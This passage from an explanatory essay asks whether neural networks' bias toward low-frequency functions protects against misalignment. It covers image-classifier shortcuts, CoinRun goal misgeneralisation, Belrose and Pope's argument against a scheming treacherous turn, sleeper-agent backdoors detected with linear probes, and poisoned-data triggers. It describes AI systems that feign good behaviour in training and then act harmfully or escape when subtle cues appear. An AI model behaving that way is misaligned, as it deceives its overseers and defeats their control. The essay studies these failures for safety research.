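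Removing these frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On the tissue pictures, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. Networks trained on the complete images had relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry things like shading and camera effects, although higher frequencies predicted the class better. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, little more than the variation between runs. Vision transformers behaved much like the convolutional networks.

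Rescaling can explain this improvement without spectral bias. After each removal, the researchers rescaled the images using the mean and standard deviation of the new training set. When they had removed the strong low frequencies, this rescaling amplified the weaker high ones, and even a linear classifier learns faster from an amplified component.

A stronger preference for low image frequencies would probably weaken the stripe shortcut, but it would strengthen the shading shortcut, so no single setting of the preference protects a classifier from both.

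### Going right instead of getting the coin

An agent can also learn a shortcut and play well while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

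Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent gets little reward in the new environment but behaves competently, as if maximising a different reward. An agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck has failed in another way, because its skills have not carried over. To make the distinction precise, they compare the explanation that an agent is pursuing some goal with the explanation that it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed.

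The problem can be hard to see in test scores, because the coin is often on the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins throughout it. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the goal's position over quite a large area before agents stopped relying on its usual location.

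The agents may have learned to go right because "go right" is a low-frequency rule, but this is an inference, since the experiments compared the agents' behaviour and not the frequency of their policies. There is some reason to think the rule is low-frequency. Across a series of screens that differ only in where the coin is, a policy that ignores the coin always gives the same output, whereas a policy that seeks it has to switch from right to left as the coin passes the character. However, this series is only one path through the space of images. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an unintended goal may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features, or because the agent gets feedback about it more often.

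The policy and the critic learned different rules. The critic predicted high rewards near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. An explanation based on which function is "simplest" would have to account for why the policy and the critic learned different ones.

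### The treacherous-turn argument

Some writers expect spectral bias to prevent a more serious failure called a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well during training but harmfully later, when it has the opportunity. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that neural networks are unlikely to develop this behaviour. They mainly dispute the argument that more possible goals lead an AI to scheme, or feign good behaviour to gain power later, than to behave honestly, and that training will therefore probably produce a scheming AI.

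*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives the point about frequency in two sentences, as one of several brief reasons. It describes low-frequency functions as those "whose outputs change little as their inputs change". A scheming AI, by contrast, has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to "subtle cues" that it is no longer in a test environment and could escape. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, attributes a similar argument to Belrose and Pope. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

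1. Training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little.
2. A treacherous turn is a large change in behaviour.
3. Subtle cues set it off, so the inputs just before and just after the turn are close together.
4. The turn is therefore a high-frequency function of the input, and training is unlikely to produce it by default.

There is good evidence for the first premise if it means that networks learn high frequencies later than low ones. Whether the premise also holds for the finished network depends on the architecture, the starting weights and how well the data cover the input space. In *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*, Pope had earlier expressed surprise that networks still work well on some tasks after researchers remove their frequency bias.

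### How high is the frequency of a switch?

A large change in behaviour does not by itself imply a high frequency. Rahaman and colleagues describe low-frequency functions as ones that "vary globally without local fluctuations", and such a function can take very different values in two broad regions. A square wave that spends half of each cycle at 1 and half at −1 has 81% of its energy in its slowest sine wave, even though its jumps are as abrupt as possible. If the function instead leaves its usual value for only 1% of each cycle, the slowest wave contains just 2% of the energy in its variation. The frequency content therefore depends heavily on the size of the region that triggers the behaviour, and Belrose and Pope's argument fits a rare and narrow trigger much better than a lasting difference between training and later use.

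Frequency also depends on how the input represents the cue. Suppose one input, $c$, is 0 during training and 1 afterwards. A system with output $1 - 2c$ changes from 1 (good behaviour) to −1 (harmful behaviour), but its output is a straight-line function of $c$. Now suppose that the only sign that training has ended is whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. The same change in behaviour then requires a parity function, the rapidly varying kind that Xu and colleagues' network got wrong. If an early layer has already computed the parity, the later layers can produce the same change with a straight-line function of it.

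Some evidence suggests that trained networks can represent such switches simply. Anthropic researchers tested "sleeper agents", language models that they had trained to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared. They used linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict when a model would misbehave. When a case of bad behaviour was compared with a case of good behaviour, the classifier scored the bad one higher more than 99% of the time. The switch was close to a linear function of the activations, though this doesn't show how hard it was to learn from the original text.

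*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) measures function frequency more directly. It studies language models trained on data in which an attacker has planted triggers with false labels. The method splits functions into low- and high-frequency parts, much as Xu and colleagues did for images. The rule connecting the trigger to the attacker's label had relatively more low-frequency content than the ordinary task, and the models learned it faster. A conspicuous trigger can therefore make a switch in behaviour easier to learn than the task. Neither these models nor the sleeper agents were convolutional.

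### Switches that training does not reward

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the training data rewarded the switch in both studies of language models, and that the robots had demonstrations of when to push and when to reposition. By definition, a treacherous turn comes after training, so a system that will turn and one that won't can have the same training loss. Even a weak bias towards low frequencies could then affect which of the two functions training selects.

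The linear example supports this reply. Because $c$ is 0 on every training input, gradient descent never changes the weight on it. If that weight starts at zero, it stays there, and the system continues to behave well when $c$ becomes 1. Similarly, in the linearised theory, adding an unnecessary high-frequency component to a function requires moving the weights further and does not improve the fit. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay cites the CoinRun result as practical evidence. Many strange rules would have fitted a training set in which 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, but the agents learned to go for the coin.

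This reply works best against a switch that serves no purpose during training. Another comment on the essay points out that anyone worried about scheming already assumes an AI capable of long-term planning and deception, so training must have overcome any bias against those abilities. If an AI behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so serves some other goal, it doesn't need a separate switch. The same planning could lead to good behaviour in one situation and harmful behaviour in another. Its outputs would still change abruptly, but a robot's outputs also change abruptly when it stops repositioning a peg and pushes it in.

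The CoinRun agents show that a system can continue smoothly from its training behaviour and still do the wrong thing. They moved right in both training and the tests, and only the position of the coin had changed. This is not an example of a treacherous turn, because the agents were not deceiving anyone.

The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has a good way to translate "deception" into frequencies. A commenter on AISafety.info's article calls the argument too vague for this reason, and adds that some opposing claims about which goals are simple are about as vague. Pope acknowledges in the roundup that the neural tangent kernel makes it easy to rank functions by frequency, but hard to tell how much learning one of them would incline a network towards deception. Pope proposed studying the kernels of trained language models, which training has probably changed in ways that make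 meaningful behaviours easier to learn, but had found no paper that tried to measure the resulting biases.
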